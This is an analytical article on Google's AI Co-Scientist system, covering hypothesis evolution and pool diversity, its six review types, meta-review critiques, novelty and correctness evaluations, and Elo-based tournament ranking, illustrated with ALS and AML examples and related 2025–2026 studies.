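"Average maximum" means that the developers took the best score for each example and averaged those scores. This measure makes sense because users mostly care about the top of the list, but a maximum also tends to rise with the number of candidates. If scores fell at random between 0 and 10, the best of five would average about 8.3 and the best of ten about 9.1, even though the candidates were no better on average. Since the Evolution agent adds hypotheses and removes none, a fair comparison requires the same number of hypotheses from the version without it. Otherwise, some of the gain may come from quantity alone.

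*HypoEvolve* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) supports the general approach with an outside experiment. It describes a system that proposes existing drugs as treatments for particular cancers. The system rewrites hypotheses with operations that closely resemble Co-Scientist's: combination, inspiration, out-of-the-box thinking, and swapping one drug for another. In each of three rounds, it adds six new hypotheses to the existing six, compares all twelve in pairs and keeps the best six.

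The evaluation used biological data that the system never saw during its search. One measure, based on gene-editing experiments in cancer cells, was how much more a given cancer depends on the drug's targets than cancers in general do. The rewriting system averaged 0.171 on this measure across 26 cancer types, against 0.039 for a model that wrote a single hypothesis and 0.115 for the best of six alternatives. One of those alternatives, a "Co-scientist scaffold", generated ideas, ranked them and gave feedback on them in a growing pool, but did not combine or mutate them.

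The scaffold was a simplified imitation that ran on GPT-5.4 mini, so its score is weak evidence of how well Google's own system performs. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting, because the scaffold never discards hypotheses. The score reflects only whether the drug's targets matter in that cancer, not whether the written mechanism is right. Even so, this result is better evidence that combining and reworking hypotheses helps than the GPQA result is, because it comes from laboratory data on a task close to one that Co-Scientist performs.

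Liu and colleagues also tested how to choose which hypotheses to rework. When they held the rewriting operations and the number of hypotheses fixed, favouring highly rated hypotheses raised both the average and the lowest score in the group. Co-Scientist's Evolution agent favours them even more strongly, taking only the top five in the pseudocode. This may improve quality, but it could also make the pool less varied.

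### Whether rewriting narrows the pool

Suppose a run begins with 50 unrelated hypotheses, and the Evolution agent reworks the top five ten times. The pool now holds 100 hypotheses, and all 50 rewrites could descend from the same five ideas. The other 45 originals are still in the pool because of the rule against overwriting, but they have received no further attention as a result of it. A scientist who reads only the top 20 hypotheses might see several versions of one mechanism.

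Zhang (2026), in *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, found that refining research ideas produced more near-duplicates. A small language model wrote 16 rough ideas on each of ten topics, and Zhang compared several ways of refining them. Near-duplicates made up 2.2% of the unrefined ideas and 23.8% after the model refined all of them. When the model refined only four varied ideas per topic, the share was 17.2%, and slightly more ideas were both strong and distinct (23.7 on average, against 21.8 when it refined them all).

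Skipping refinement didn't help, because none of the unrefined ideas met the standard for a strong idea. But that standard rewarded details that refinement adds, such as a named dataset, a baseline and an implementation plan, so the score of zero may understate the quality of the rough ideas. The duplicate figures may also be too high, because the test compared the meaning of whole texts, and proposals that follow the same template can look alike even when their central ideas differ. The same 3-billion-parameter model both wrote and judged the ideas, and Gemini 2.0 might behave differently.

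There is similar evidence from problems where a computer can calculate the score. Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, used language models to search for molecules, equations and algorithms. When the search repeatedly selected the top candidates and bred new ones from them, variety collapsed. Their remedy was to run a second, more tolerant population alongside the first and let the two exchange candidates. In each population, the chance of selecting a candidate depends on its score and on a number β that sets how strict the selection is:

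chance of selection ∝ exp(β × score)

A candidate that scores one point higher than another is about 7.4 times as likely to be selected when β is 2, but only 1.6 times as likely when β is 0.5. Weaker candidates therefore survive longer in the tolerant population, and any that improve can move to the other population. With the same number of evaluations, the two-population search found better and more varied candidates. This suggests that a system can gain variety without giving up quality, at least where scoring is reliable.

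A less worrying result comes from *EvoGens* (2026), which describes another evolutionary system for scientific ideas. Diversity rose every round, although by less each time, and novelty levelled off after the first round. Rewriting evidently does not have to make a pool of ideas less diverse, and the outcome depends on which ideas a system selects and how it changes them.

Repeating the same kind of rewrite seems to stop producing useful changes quickly. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a machine-learning conference ten times each. With randomness turned off, the text stopped changing after 2.6 rounds on average. They told the model to preserve every claim and result, so this is evidence about wording and only a hint about ideas. Still, it suggests that the Evolution agent would do better to switch strategies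 after two or three passes with the same one.

Co-Scientist has several safeguards against a narrow pool of hypotheses. It looks for gaps through research expansion and moves away from existing ideas through out-of-the-box thinking. The Proximity agent can detect similar hypotheses, and scientists can add hypotheses of their own. The first two safeguards share a weakness, because they rely on the same base model that filled the pool to generate what is missing from it.

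Mixing in other base models, which Gottweis and colleagues say the design allows, might help less than expected. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 25 language models that each answered open-ended questions 50 times, and found that the models often expressed the same core idea in different words. The 50 most similar responses to a question came from about eight models on average. They would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinct style of answer.

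In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) think that the original Artificial Hivemind paper overstated its case because it compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which are naturally less alike. They still found some excess similarity under a stricter comparison. But they also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied, whereas the original paper had concluded that the remedy had to come from training. This is encouraging for Co-Scientist, which relies mainly on prompts for variety.

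A later system changes the choice of parents instead. *CytoCoScientist* (2026) also has separate steps for generating and evolving hypotheses, but it weighs each hypothesis's rating against the number of times it has already served as a parent. It uses a method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", which in its usual form adds a bonus for neglected options:

priority = rating + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

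Here N is the total number of selections, n is the number of times the system has selected this hypothesis, and c sets the size of the bonus. A hypothesis selected 4 times gets a bonus 2.5 times as large as one selected 25 times, so a promising idea in eighth place eventually gets selected. In Co-Scientist's pseudocode, the Evolution agent would skip that idea until it won enough matches to reach the top five.

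## How hypotheses are reviewed and how the criticism is reused

The Reflection agent, which Google DeepMind calls a "virtual peer reviewer", can review a hypothesis in six ways. The Meta-review agent then turns recurring criticisms into guidance for the other agents.

### The six reviews

Gottweis and colleagues describe the reviews in this order:

| Review | What goes in | What comes out | Error it can catch |
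|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | The hypothesis and the default criteria, with no search | A quick judgement of correctness, quality, novelty and safety | An obvious flaw |
| Full | The hypothesis and articles from a literature search | Related work, comments on the main assumptions, and a list of known and new aspects | A claim that the literature contradicts, or an idea someone has already published |
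| Deep verification | The hypothesis and earlier reviews of it | A verdict on each assumption | A false step inside a long argument |
| Observation | The hypothesis and an article reporting experiments | One of five labels, with reasons | A conflict with known results |
| Simulation | The proposed mechanism or experiment | Ways in which it could fail | A step that would not work in practice |
| Recurrent | The hypothesis, earlier reviews and tournament results | A revised full review | A common fault that the first review missed |

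The initial review relies on the model's existing knowledge, so the system can drop a plainly bad hypothesis before running a search. The full review takes more work because the agent has to find and read articles, either on the web or in a collection that the scientist supplies. According to Google DeepMind, the system now also uses ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, and UniProt, a database of proteins.

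To judge novelty, the full review separates what is known from what is new. The sample review of the ALS hypothesis lists six aspects that researchers have already explored, including the build-up of TDP-43 in the wrong part of the cell and damage to the nuclear pore in several brain diseases. It then lists five new aspects, three of which form the core of the hypothesis: stress modifies Nup98 and Nup62, the modified proteins interact differently with TDP-43, and TDP-43 gets stuck at the pore.

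The other two are weaker. One is that the idea might lead to early treatment, which is a possible benefit rather than a new claim. The other is that the hypothesis covers more kinds of stress than an earlier version did, which is little help in comparing it with other people's work. The sample also uses the phrase "our hypothesis", as if the reviewer had helped write it. That may be a slip, but the same base model did write both texts.

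### Deep verification of the ALS hypothesis

Deep verification breaks a hypothesis into assumptions and, where possible, into smaller sub-assumptions. The agent rewrites each one to make sense without the rest of the argument, then evaluates it separately. If an assumption is wrong, the agent checks whether the hypothesis depends on it. An error in a fundamental assumption invalidates the hypothesis, but the Evolution agent can later fix errors in less important assumptions.

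The published sample lists nine assumptions for the ALS hypothesis before it breaks off. It evaluates only the first and labels none of them fatal or repairable. Applying the rule by hand, with the three overlapping assumptions about binding merged into one row, gives roughly this:

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Stress causes chemical changes such as phosphorylation | Nothing starts the chain of events | Fatal |
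| TDP-43 is found at the nuclear pore | The pore has nothing to trap | Fatal |
| Nup98 and Nup62 interact with TDP-43 | If only one does, the hypothesis can drop the other; if neither does, it fails | Repairable or fatal |
| The altered interaction makes the pore retain TDP-43 | The central step is missing, since the change might equally release TDP-43 | Fatal |
| The stress is strong enough to affect where TDP-43 goes | The idea might still hold under more severe stress | Repairable |
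| Disrupted transport leads to the damage seen in ALS | The mechanism may be real but does not explain the disease | Fatal for this research goal |
| Motor neurons are more vulnerable than other cells | The hypothesis needs another reason why these cells die | Repairable |

The row on Nup98 and Nup62 shows why breaking an assumption into sub-assumptions helps. A single verdict of "false" on the pair could rule out the whole idea, while a separate verdict on each might keep half of it.

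The sample's assessment of the first assumption describes how cells respond when misfolded proteins build up. An enzyme called PERK attaches a phosphate group to itself and then to another protein, which slows the production of new proteins. The evidence on O-GlcNAcylation, the attachment of a sugar to a protein, is more mixed, since some studies report that it increases under stress and others that it decreases. The agent concludes that the evidence "strongly supports" the assumption that stress can cause such changes, but the printed assessment cites no articles for these claims.

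The conclusion is reasonable, but the statement is much weaker than the one the hypothesis needs. Biologists already know that stress leads to the phosphorylation of many proteins. The ALS hypothesis requires stress to modify Nup98 and Nup62 in particular, and according to the sample full review, that narrower claim still needs experimental verification. The narrower claim may appear in the part of the list that the supplement omits. Even so, the sample shows that rewriting assumptions to stand alone can remove specific details and make an open question look settled.

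Another version of deep verification uses probing questions. In the published example, the hypothesis is that reparixin, a drug that blocks the receptors CXCR1 and CXCR2, could treat acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), a blood cancer. The agent asks why blocking these receptors would be enough when AML has several other ways to keep growing. It answers with five points in the drug's favour and concludes that the study plan is a good way to find out.

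The question is good, but the answer strays from the scientist's goal of finding a drug that stops AML cell lines from multiplying in a laboratory test. The main defence of reparixin is that it changes the tumour's surroundings by keeping certain immune cells away, but a dish of cancer cells doesn't contain those surroundings. The agent notes that ordinary cell-killing tests might not fully capture the effect, but doesn't treat this as a reason to doubt that the drug meets the goal.

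### Observation, simulation and recurrent reviews

An observation review tests whether a hypothesis helps explain results that scientists have already reported. The model extracts observations from an article and checks whether each one would appear if the hypothesis were true. It then chooses one of five labels: already explained, other explanations more likely, missing piece, neutral or disproved. "Missing piece" means the hypothesis offers a new and plausible explanation, and the agent adds such findings to the text of the hypothesis.

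The prompt also tells the model to choose "neutral" when an observation would be expected anyway. This matters because evidence supports a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis makes it more likely:

strength of support = P(observation, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(observation, if it is false)

A ratio near 1 means that the observation provides almost no evidence for or against the hypothesis. For example, the ALS hypothesis predicts transport defects in affected cells, but so do several rival explanations. Gottweis and colleagues report that the observation review found nothing important for the ALS hypothesis, and they describe this as a common result.

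The positive example concerns pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which spread between bacterial species. The hypothesis under review is that they travel partly inside vesicles, small bubbles that bacteria shed. The review cites as support that related elements are widespread in bacteria that readily make and absorb vesicles. But many bacteria make vesicles, so this could easily be true even if cf-PICIs spread in some other way. Laboratory experiments supported an explanation centred on the tails of phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria.

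In a simulation review, the model works through a mechanism or experiment step by step and identifies where it could fail. For the ALS experiment, it might identify that arsenite, one of the proposed sources of stress, could disturb transport without affecting Nup98 or Nup62. The method assumes that language models have learned enough about the world to predict what would happen. Gottweis and colleagues state this assumption, but they publish no prompt, sample or ablation for the simulation review.

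The recurrent review repeats the full review later in the run, when the system can draw on more criticism and tournament results. In the ablations, the recurrent review is a full review with guidance from the Meta-review agent.

### How one review's criticism reaches the others

The Meta-review agent's prompt contains the research goal, the scientist's preferences and a set of reviews. The agent is instructed to identify recurring criticisms and give practical advice for future proposals, without evaluating individual proposals. According to the Methods, it also draws on the tournament debates. The system then appends the agent's critique to the other agents' prompts.

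The ALS samples show how a single objection can travel:

1. A review of the nuclear pore hypothesis objects that it gives no strong reason why motor neurons should suffer most.
2. The Meta-review agent finds the same gap in many other hypotheses and includes it in the critique.
3. The prompt for a simulated debate has a slot for an overview of the reviews, so the next debaters can read that their hypothesis should explain why motor neurons are vulnerable.
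4. Later reviews can check whether it does.

The critique most often faults hypotheses for not showing whether a mechanism starts ALS or results from it. It recommends experiments that follow cells over time and others that block the supposed cause. It also warns against calling any mechanism the "key switch" for ALS without very strong evidence.

Some of the advice conflicts. According to a review of the nuclear pore hypothesis, focusing on two proteins and two kinds of chemical change may be too narrow, but the critique recommends that future authors name specific proteins and changes. It notes that breadth and specificity must be balanced and recommends choosing the more testable option. Gottweis and colleagues have the Generation agent use the feedback selectively so that it does not write hypotheses merely to satisfy the reviewers.

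They explain the purpose of the critique with a hypothetical search for an existing drug to treat ALS. The drug would have to cross the blood-brain barrier, a layer of tightly joined cells that keeps many substances out of the brain. Suppose that 90% of individual reviews notice when a drug cannot cross it. This figure is an illustration and not a measurement. Among 20 drugs with the problem, the reviews would miss two on average, and the chance of catching all 20 would be small:

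0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The Meta-review agent would find the barrier mentioned in many reviews and add it to the critique. Every later review would include an explicit instruction to check for it, which should bring the share close to 100%.

This works because most reviews already catch the problem. If only 5% did, a summary of common faults might leave it out. The critique can therefore make the model's usual checks more consistent, but it is unlikely to reveal problems the model usually misses. It could also spread a mistaken objection if enough reviews made the same mistake.

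### What "self-improvement" means

The critique changes the agents' behaviour by changing what they read:

before: review = Gemini(instructions, hypothesis)

after: review = Gemini(instructions, critique, hypothesis)

Gemini is the same in both lines. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, usually with an algorithm called back-propagation. Co-Scientist does not change Gemini's weights, so deleting the critique would bring back the old behaviour.

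Gottweis and colleagues describe this reuse of criticism as learning without back-propagation, and they use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in their conclusion. Elsewhere, that phrase usually means AI systems helping to build more capable AI systems, which Co-Scientist does not do. Its improvement also seems to last for only one research goal, because the published design has no step that carries a critique over to a new goal, and advice about motor neurons would be little help in a study of liver disease.

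The feedback loop also includes no experiments. Li (2026) argues in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that the strength of a scientific claim should depend on whether its evaluator is independent, reliable and grounded in the real world. Co-Scientist's literature searches provide some grounding, but the agents that review hypotheses and summarise the criticism use the same base model as the agent that writes the hypotheses. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about research agents in general in *Autonomous Research Agents*: self-criticism, search and memory do not guarantee that a claim has been independently checked.

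Over a run, the hypotheses could therefore get steadily better at satisfying the system's own reviewers without becoming more likely to be true. This risk depends on how good the reviews are, which the ablations partly measure.

### The research overview

The Meta-review agent writes the critique for the other agents, but it writes the research overview mainly for the scientist.

The ALS sample begins with three broad directions: damage to mitochondria (the structures that supply a cell's energy), problems in processing RNA, and problems in folding and transporting proteins. Each direction has a rationale and a summary of recent findings, followed by narrower topics. Each topic explains what to study and why, and gives an example experiment. One topic under mitochondria is the possibility that faulty DNA repair is a primary cause of ALS. The proposed experiment is to measure a repair enzyme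 called OGG1 in motor neurons grown from patients' cells, then remove or boost parts of the repair system to see what changes.

Several entries include the question of whether a defect causes the disease or results from it, which was also the main concern in the critique. The critique may have influenced these entries, though a model might well raise this question about any disease.

The overview is much broader than the three-sentence research goal, which was about phosphorylation in the nuclear pore. The pore appears only in the third direction, alongside protein disposal and other topics. This breadth could help a scientist who wants to see the whole field, but one with a specific question would probably get more from the individual hypotheses.

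The suggested contact in the sample is an expert on OGG1 who has worked with mice that overproduce it. The developers removed the expert's name. The agent puts an overview into a standard format, such as a grant application, using constrained decoding, which limits the words the model can produce at each point so that the text fits a template.

The Generation agent's research expansion strategy also relies on the overview. Since the overview is based on the top-ranked hypotheses, it may leave out promising ideas that ranked low.

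### Novelty with and without search

Gottweis and colleagues tested how web search affects reviews with their paper QA benchmark, which uses ideas from recent biology papers. The Reflection agent scored the ideas out of 10, first without search and then with it. Good reviews would score these published ideas low on novelty and high on correctness.

| Score | Without search (95% interval) | With search (95% interval) |
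|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 6.14 (5.93–6.34) | 2.38 (2.10–2.67) |
| Correctness | 7.40 (7.16–7.64) | 8.46 (8.20–8.73) |

The drop in novelty is large, taking the average idea from "very likely novel" to "trivially modified" on the developers' scale. However, the search had no date limit, so the agent could find the papers that the ideas came from. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether the agent can find an existing paper, which is easier than judging how far an idea goes beyond related work.

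The papers appeared after the model's training data ended, so the ideas were new compared with that data. This also makes the high score without search less damning than it seems, though Gottweis and colleagues call it a hallucination of novelty. Because the initial review has no search, it can't reliably remove ideas that someone has recently published.

The test contains no truly new ideas, so a reviewer that called everything unoriginal would have done even better. A fuller test would include new ideas and block access to the source papers. Looking up earlier work is still valuable, because it can keep scientists from spending months on an experiment that somebody has already done. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, only 38% had any reported method for verifying novelty.

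In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) tested judgement more directly. They collected 1,381 research ideas with novelty ratings from human experts, then gave language models each idea together with related work, so the models didn't have to find the papers. The models' reasoning closely resembled the experts', but the two groups' novelty scores often differed.

*Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) examines those errors on the same benchmark, where scores run from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). The models' ratings were off by about one point on average. They clustered around 3 and 4, and the models almost never identified the least and most novel ideas correctly, although Gemini 3 Pro sometimes used the ends of the scale. The best macro-F1 score, which weights the five ratings equally, was 17.1 out of 100.

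These results are a problem for Co-Scientist because it most needs accurate judgments at the ends of the scale, to discard old ideas and notice the few highly original ones. They are also a reason not to trust a novelty review too much because it is well argued, since a model can write sensible reasons and still reach the wrong verdict.

Whether a hypothesis counts as novel also depends on the definition of novelty. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) counts an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in at least one core respect, such as its purpose or mechanism. The ALS hypothesis easily meets that standard because it names two specific proteins and two specific chemical changes, but so would almost any sufficiently detailed combination. The Meta-review agent seems to apply a stricter standard, since it criticizes many of the ALS ideas for building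 on existing knowledge only in small steps.

### How well reviews predict correctness

The rise in correctness scores from 7.40 to 8.46 has the same weakness as the novelty result. All the ideas were supposed to be correct, so a reviewer that began giving higher scores to everything would appear to improve. The agent may also have found the source paper and raised the score because the paper supported the idea.

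AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, is a better measure because it compares right answers with wrong ones.

| Change | Benchmark | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding search | GPQA diamond | 0.643 | 0.651 |
| Adding the meta-review critique | GPQA diamond | 0.629 | 0.634 |
| Adding the meta-review critique | Paper QA | 0.521 | 0.597 |

On GPQA, search helped rank less than one more pair in every 100 correctly. Search may help more elsewhere, since GPQA's questions were designed to be "Google-proof". The critique added even less. Its GPQA test covered 1,680 ideas, which gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.014 by the usual formula, so a gain of 0.005 could easily be chance.

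A full review with search scored 0.651 in the first GPQA experiment, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 0.629 in the second, which used the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, although both should be the same kind of review. The two experiments may have used different sets of ideas. The gap between the scores is larger than the improvement from search or from the critique.

The paper QA result is more encouraging. On this task, which is closer to real research, the critique raised the AUC by 0.076 across 600 ideas. But the AUC started at only 0.521, so a full review was barely better than chance at picking out the correct hypothesis. This may be partly because the benchmark rewards rediscovering one particular hypothesis, so a true idea could be counted as wrong.

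To see what these numbers mean for a filter, imagine 100 hypotheses of which 20 are right. The system keeps the 50 with the highest review scores and discards the rest. If the scores of right and wrong hypotheses follow bell curves of equal width, the average results are:

| AUC | Right hypotheses kept | Right hypotheses discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 (chance) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.521 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
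| 0.597 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.651 | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.900 (for comparison) | 18.8 | 1.2 |

Even at the best AUC in the published tests, the filter would discard about a third of the right hypotheses, and the 50 survivors would still include more than 36 wrong ones. It would be safer to discard only hypotheses with a specific, serious error and let the rest go on to the tournament. The tournament judges are prompted to ignore the numerical scores in the reviews, which seems wise because the scores are so uninformative.

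Several reviews of the same hypothesis could do better than one if they make different mistakes. Under the same assumptions, averaging five fully independent reviews would raise an AUC of 0.65 to about 0.81. If their errors had a correlation of 0.7, averaging would raise it to only about 0.67. Co-Scientist's reviews use different methods, which should make their errors less alike, but they share a base model. Gottweis and colleagues do not report how well the six reviews perform together. They measured whether the critique improves reviews, but not whether it leads the Generation agent to write better hypotheses.

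### Missed errors and false alarms

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to require a correction or retraction. Across eight runs, the models rarely found the same errors again. If Co-Scientist's reviews are similarly inconsistent, repeating them would reveal more faults, but the Meta-review agent might ignore a real fault because only one review mentioned it.

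A year later, Google researchers returned to part of the same collection. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) covers 29 errors in equations and proofs from 26 mathematics and computer science papers, and reports that a single request to a language model would have caught more than half. Progress on proofs won't carry over fully to biology, because a reader can often find a mistake in a proof from the text alone, while it takes an experiment to find out whether stress makes a nuclear pore retain TDP-43.

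A model that objects to everything is also a poor reviewer, even if it finds more errors. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), all three models tested reported "clear errors" in most of the articles they read from eight journals, and Gemma 3 27B did so for nearly every article. The number of alleged errors depended much more on the model than on the journal. A reviewer like that would give the Meta-review agent a long list of recurring faults, many of which might reflect the model more than the hypotheses.

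One remedy is to review the criticism itself. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a system in which one model looks for objective mistakes, such as faulty calculations, and a second model checks each finding and removes false alarms. Co-Scientist's deep verification assesses whether an error matters to the hypothesis, but the published design has no separate step for checking whether the error is real.

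Deep verification has no published ablation, but *FLAWS* (2025) suggests how to run one. Its benchmark inserts errors that undermine papers' main claims, producing 713 paper-error pairs, and tests whether models can locate the errors. Developers could similarly plant a false assumption in a hypothesis and test whether the Reflection agent finds it and recognises that it is fatal.

### What a literature search can miss

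The ALS samples reflect Co-Scientist's reliance on open-access literature. The full review names seven related articles, at least four of which come from PubMed Central, a free archive, or Frontiers, an open-access publisher. The sample novelty review calls its sources "abstracts", which suggests that Co-Scientist may sometimes assess an article from its abstract alone. It could then easily miss an idea that appears only in a paper's discussion section. Scientists can reduce the problem by supplying papers from their own library.

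Missing negative results affect the assessment of a hypothesis's correctness as well as its novelty. Suppose that ten laboratories test whether modified Nup62 holds on to TDP-43. One sees the effect and publishes it, while the other nine see no effect and publish nothing. A search would find only the supportive article, so the full review would probably judge the assumption plausible. Better reasoning would not solve this, because the nine negative results aren't in the literature.

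The articles that the agent does find may also be wrong, and Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the system can pass on erroneous or irreproducible findings. They plan to check more facts against external databases and to develop agents that trace a claim back to a particular figure or dataset. Tracing would show how strong the evidence for a claim is, but it would not reveal unpublished experiments. Scientists may learn more about those by asking the researchers whom the overview suggests contacting, since people in a field often know what others have tried without success.

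## How hypotheses are compared and ranked

A single review is a weak guide to whether a hypothesis is right, so Co-Scientist also compares hypotheses with one another. The Ranking agent runs a tournament in which a model reads two hypotheses at a time and picks the better one. This is more practical than scoring each hypothesis out of 10 because it doesn't require a consistent standard for what a 7 means. The results determine which hypotheses the Evolution agent reworks, which ones reach the research overview and which the scientist reads first.

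### How a match changes the ratings

The tournament uses Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo developed for chess players. Every hypothesis starts at 1200. Before a match between hypotheses A and B, the difference between their ratings gives A an expected score, which is its estimated chance of winning:

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

After the match, A's rating changes according to how far the result differed from that expectation:

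new rating of A = old rating of A + K × (result − expected score of A)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. Co-Scientist's pseudocode has a line for calculating new ratings but gives no formula or constants, so the examples here use the 400 and a K of 32 from chess.

Suppose the nuclear pore hypothesis for ALS enters the tournament and is matched against another new hypothesis, that faulty DNA repair causes the disease. Both have a rating of 1200, so each has an expected score of 0.5. If the nuclear pore hypothesis wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points and rises to 1216, while the DNA repair hypothesis drops to 1184.

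It then meets an established hypothesis with a rating of 1400. Its expected score is now only about 0.26, so a win would earn more than a loss would cost:

| | Nuclear pore hypothesis | Established hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the match | 1216 | 1400 |
| If the nuclear pore hypothesis wins | 1240 | 1376 |
| If the established hypothesis wins | 1208 | 1408 |

Each new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200, and the winner of a comparison gains as many points as the loser loses. The average rating in the pool therefore stays at 1200 regardless of the hypotheses' quality. A rating of 1400 means that a hypothesis has done well against the others in its run, but a hypothesis rated 1200 in a stronger pool could easily be better.

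Small rating gaps also mean little. A 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of matches. Luck alone would typically leave a hypothesis about 40 points above or below equally good opponents rated 1200 after ten matches with a K of 32. A scientist should probably treat two hypotheses 30 points apart as tied.

Standard Elo also treats narrow and overwhelming wins the same. Gottweis and colleagues mention possible extensions and cite Kovalchik's work on ratings that account for the margin of victory. In Co-Scientist, the judge's confidence could serve as the margin, but this would help only if the judge were more confident when it was right.

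### Which hypotheses meet

Matching every pair of hypotheses in the tournament would take a lot of computation, so the Ranking agent limits the number and length of matches. It plays only some of the possible matches, prioritizing newer and higher-ranked hypotheses, and is more likely to pair similar ones. It compares top-ranked hypotheses in multi-turn debates and lower-ranked ones in a single turn.

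Giving new hypotheses priority makes sense because their initial rating of 1200 contains no information before they have played any matches. Giving top-ranked hypotheses priority concentrates effort on the ones the scientist will look at, but it can disadvantage a good hypothesis that loses its early matches. A hypothesis that would win 70% of its matches in the long run still has a 9% chance of losing the first two. It would then be rated about 1169 and have lower priority for further matches.

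Pairing similar hypotheses lets the judge focus on where they differ. For example, two versions of the nuclear pore hypothesis might differ only on whether Nup98 is involved, while comparing a nuclear pore hypothesis with a mitochondrial one raises many questions at once.

The drawback is that a fixed average can make ratings misleading when groups of hypotheses don't play each other. Suppose a run has ten hypotheses about the nuclear pore and ten about mitochondria, and each plays only within its own group. No points pass between the groups, so both average 1200 even if every nuclear pore hypothesis is better than every mitochondrial one. The best mitochondrial hypothesis could then have the same rating as the best nuclear pore hypothesis. Matches between the groups correct this, and some should occur near the top because top-ranked hypotheses get priority for matches. Among lower-ranked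 hypotheses, comparing ratings across groups may be nearly meaningless.

The pseudocode has a different pairing rule, which favours new hypotheses "or those with similar Elo ratings". Hypotheses with similar ratings need not have similar content. Two unrelated ideas can both be rated 1350, and a simplified copy of a hypothesis enters at 1200 even if its parent is at 1500. Pairing by rating is common in chess because an even match gives more information about relative strength than a predictable one. It would also pair hypotheses from different similarity groups, so a rebuilt system might do best to use both rules.

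### The similarity graph

The Proximity agent scores how similar each pair of hypotheses is. It stores the scores as a graph in which each point is a hypothesis and each connection records the similarity score of the two hypotheses it joins.

The pseudocode suggests calculating the scores from text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

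similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. Gottweis and colleagues do not say whether they use this measure, and their ablation uses scores from 1 to 5, so the version they tested may have worked differently. The agent also takes the research goal into account. Without that adjustment, most hypotheses about ALS might look alike because they all discuss motor neurons and TDP-43.

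The graph helps arrange matches and also lets the system group related ideas for the scientist. Someone who has read one hypothesis about Nup62 can quickly find the others, or skip them and look at a different mechanism.

The graph can also identify duplicates, which waste reviews and matches. The developers have not published a similarity threshold or a rule for choosing which copy to keep. Because the Evolution agent produces near-copies on purpose, removing one of two similar hypotheses too early might discard an improved version, or the original that the rule against overwriting was meant to protect.

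In the published ablation, the developers compared similarity with quality on the paper QA benchmark. Pairs with a similarity of 4 or 5 consistently differed little in their quality scores, while pairs at 1 or 2 showed a much wider range of differences. The developers conclude that the agent groups similar ideas effectively and so supports a diverse search.

The result gives some support to the scores, since a measure that grouped unrelated ideas would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The evidence is only indirect, because two hypotheses can be equally good and have nothing in common. The ablation also did not test whether the graph removes the right duplicates, makes the search more diverse or improves the ranking.

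Pairing similar hypotheses creates a difficulty if they tend to be about equally good, because the Ranking agent is then choosing the matches that are hardest to judge. These matches would be the most informative with a very accurate judge, but a mediocre one would be close to guessing.

### The two judging prompts

The prompt for a single-turn comparison instructs the model to act as an expert evaluator. It contains the research goal, the evaluation criteria, any extra notes, the two hypotheses and a review of each. The model must ignore the reviews' numerical scores, which may not be comparable, and give a short rationale before naming the winner.

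The debate prompt contains the same material but has the model simulate a panel of experts. The panel has no initial preference and must assume that only one hypothesis can go ahead. In the first turn, it summarises both hypotheses and their reviews. In later turns, it asks clarifying questions, looks for weaknesses and assesses each hypothesis for correctness, usefulness, detail and novelty, and judges whether it is worth implementing. The discussion has the same length limits as the Generation agent's debates and ends with a verdict.

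This is a discussion among neutral judges, whereas in the pseudocode one scientist defends each hypothesis. The difference could affect the results, because a scientist defending a hypothesis has a reason to look for the best argument for it, while neutral judges can agree too soon.

It is also unclear whether each turn of a debate is a separate request to the model. The Generation agent's debate prompt has a slot for the transcript so far, but the judging prompt does not. The model may therefore write the whole discussion in one response, and the "multi-turn" debate would then be a structured way of reasoning before it answers.

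The debate prompt includes correctness in its fixed instructions, while the single-turn prompt tells the model to judge by a list of attributes taken from the research goal. For the ALS goal, the configuration lists only "Novelty, Feasibility" as attributes, and its preferences ask for a novel hypothesis with a detailed mechanism. Unless the notes in that run mention correctness, the single-turn judge's information about it would come mainly from the reviews.

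Both prompts could favour detailed hypotheses. A hypothesis that specifies Nup98, Nup62 and two chemical changes is less likely to be true than one that proposes some change in the nuclear pore, because every situation that fits the specific version also fits the vague one. Scientists usually want the specific version because they can test it, so a high rating partly reflects that usefulness rather than how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

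The single-turn prompt has a minor inconsistency in how the model should report the winner. The first instruction is to finish with "better idea:" and the winner's number, but the last line uses "better hypothesis:" instead. Anyone copying the prompt would lose some results if their software looked for only one of these phrases.

### Accuracy and order effects

Gottweis and colleagues tested both prompts on matches between a right answer and a wrong one, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash as base models.

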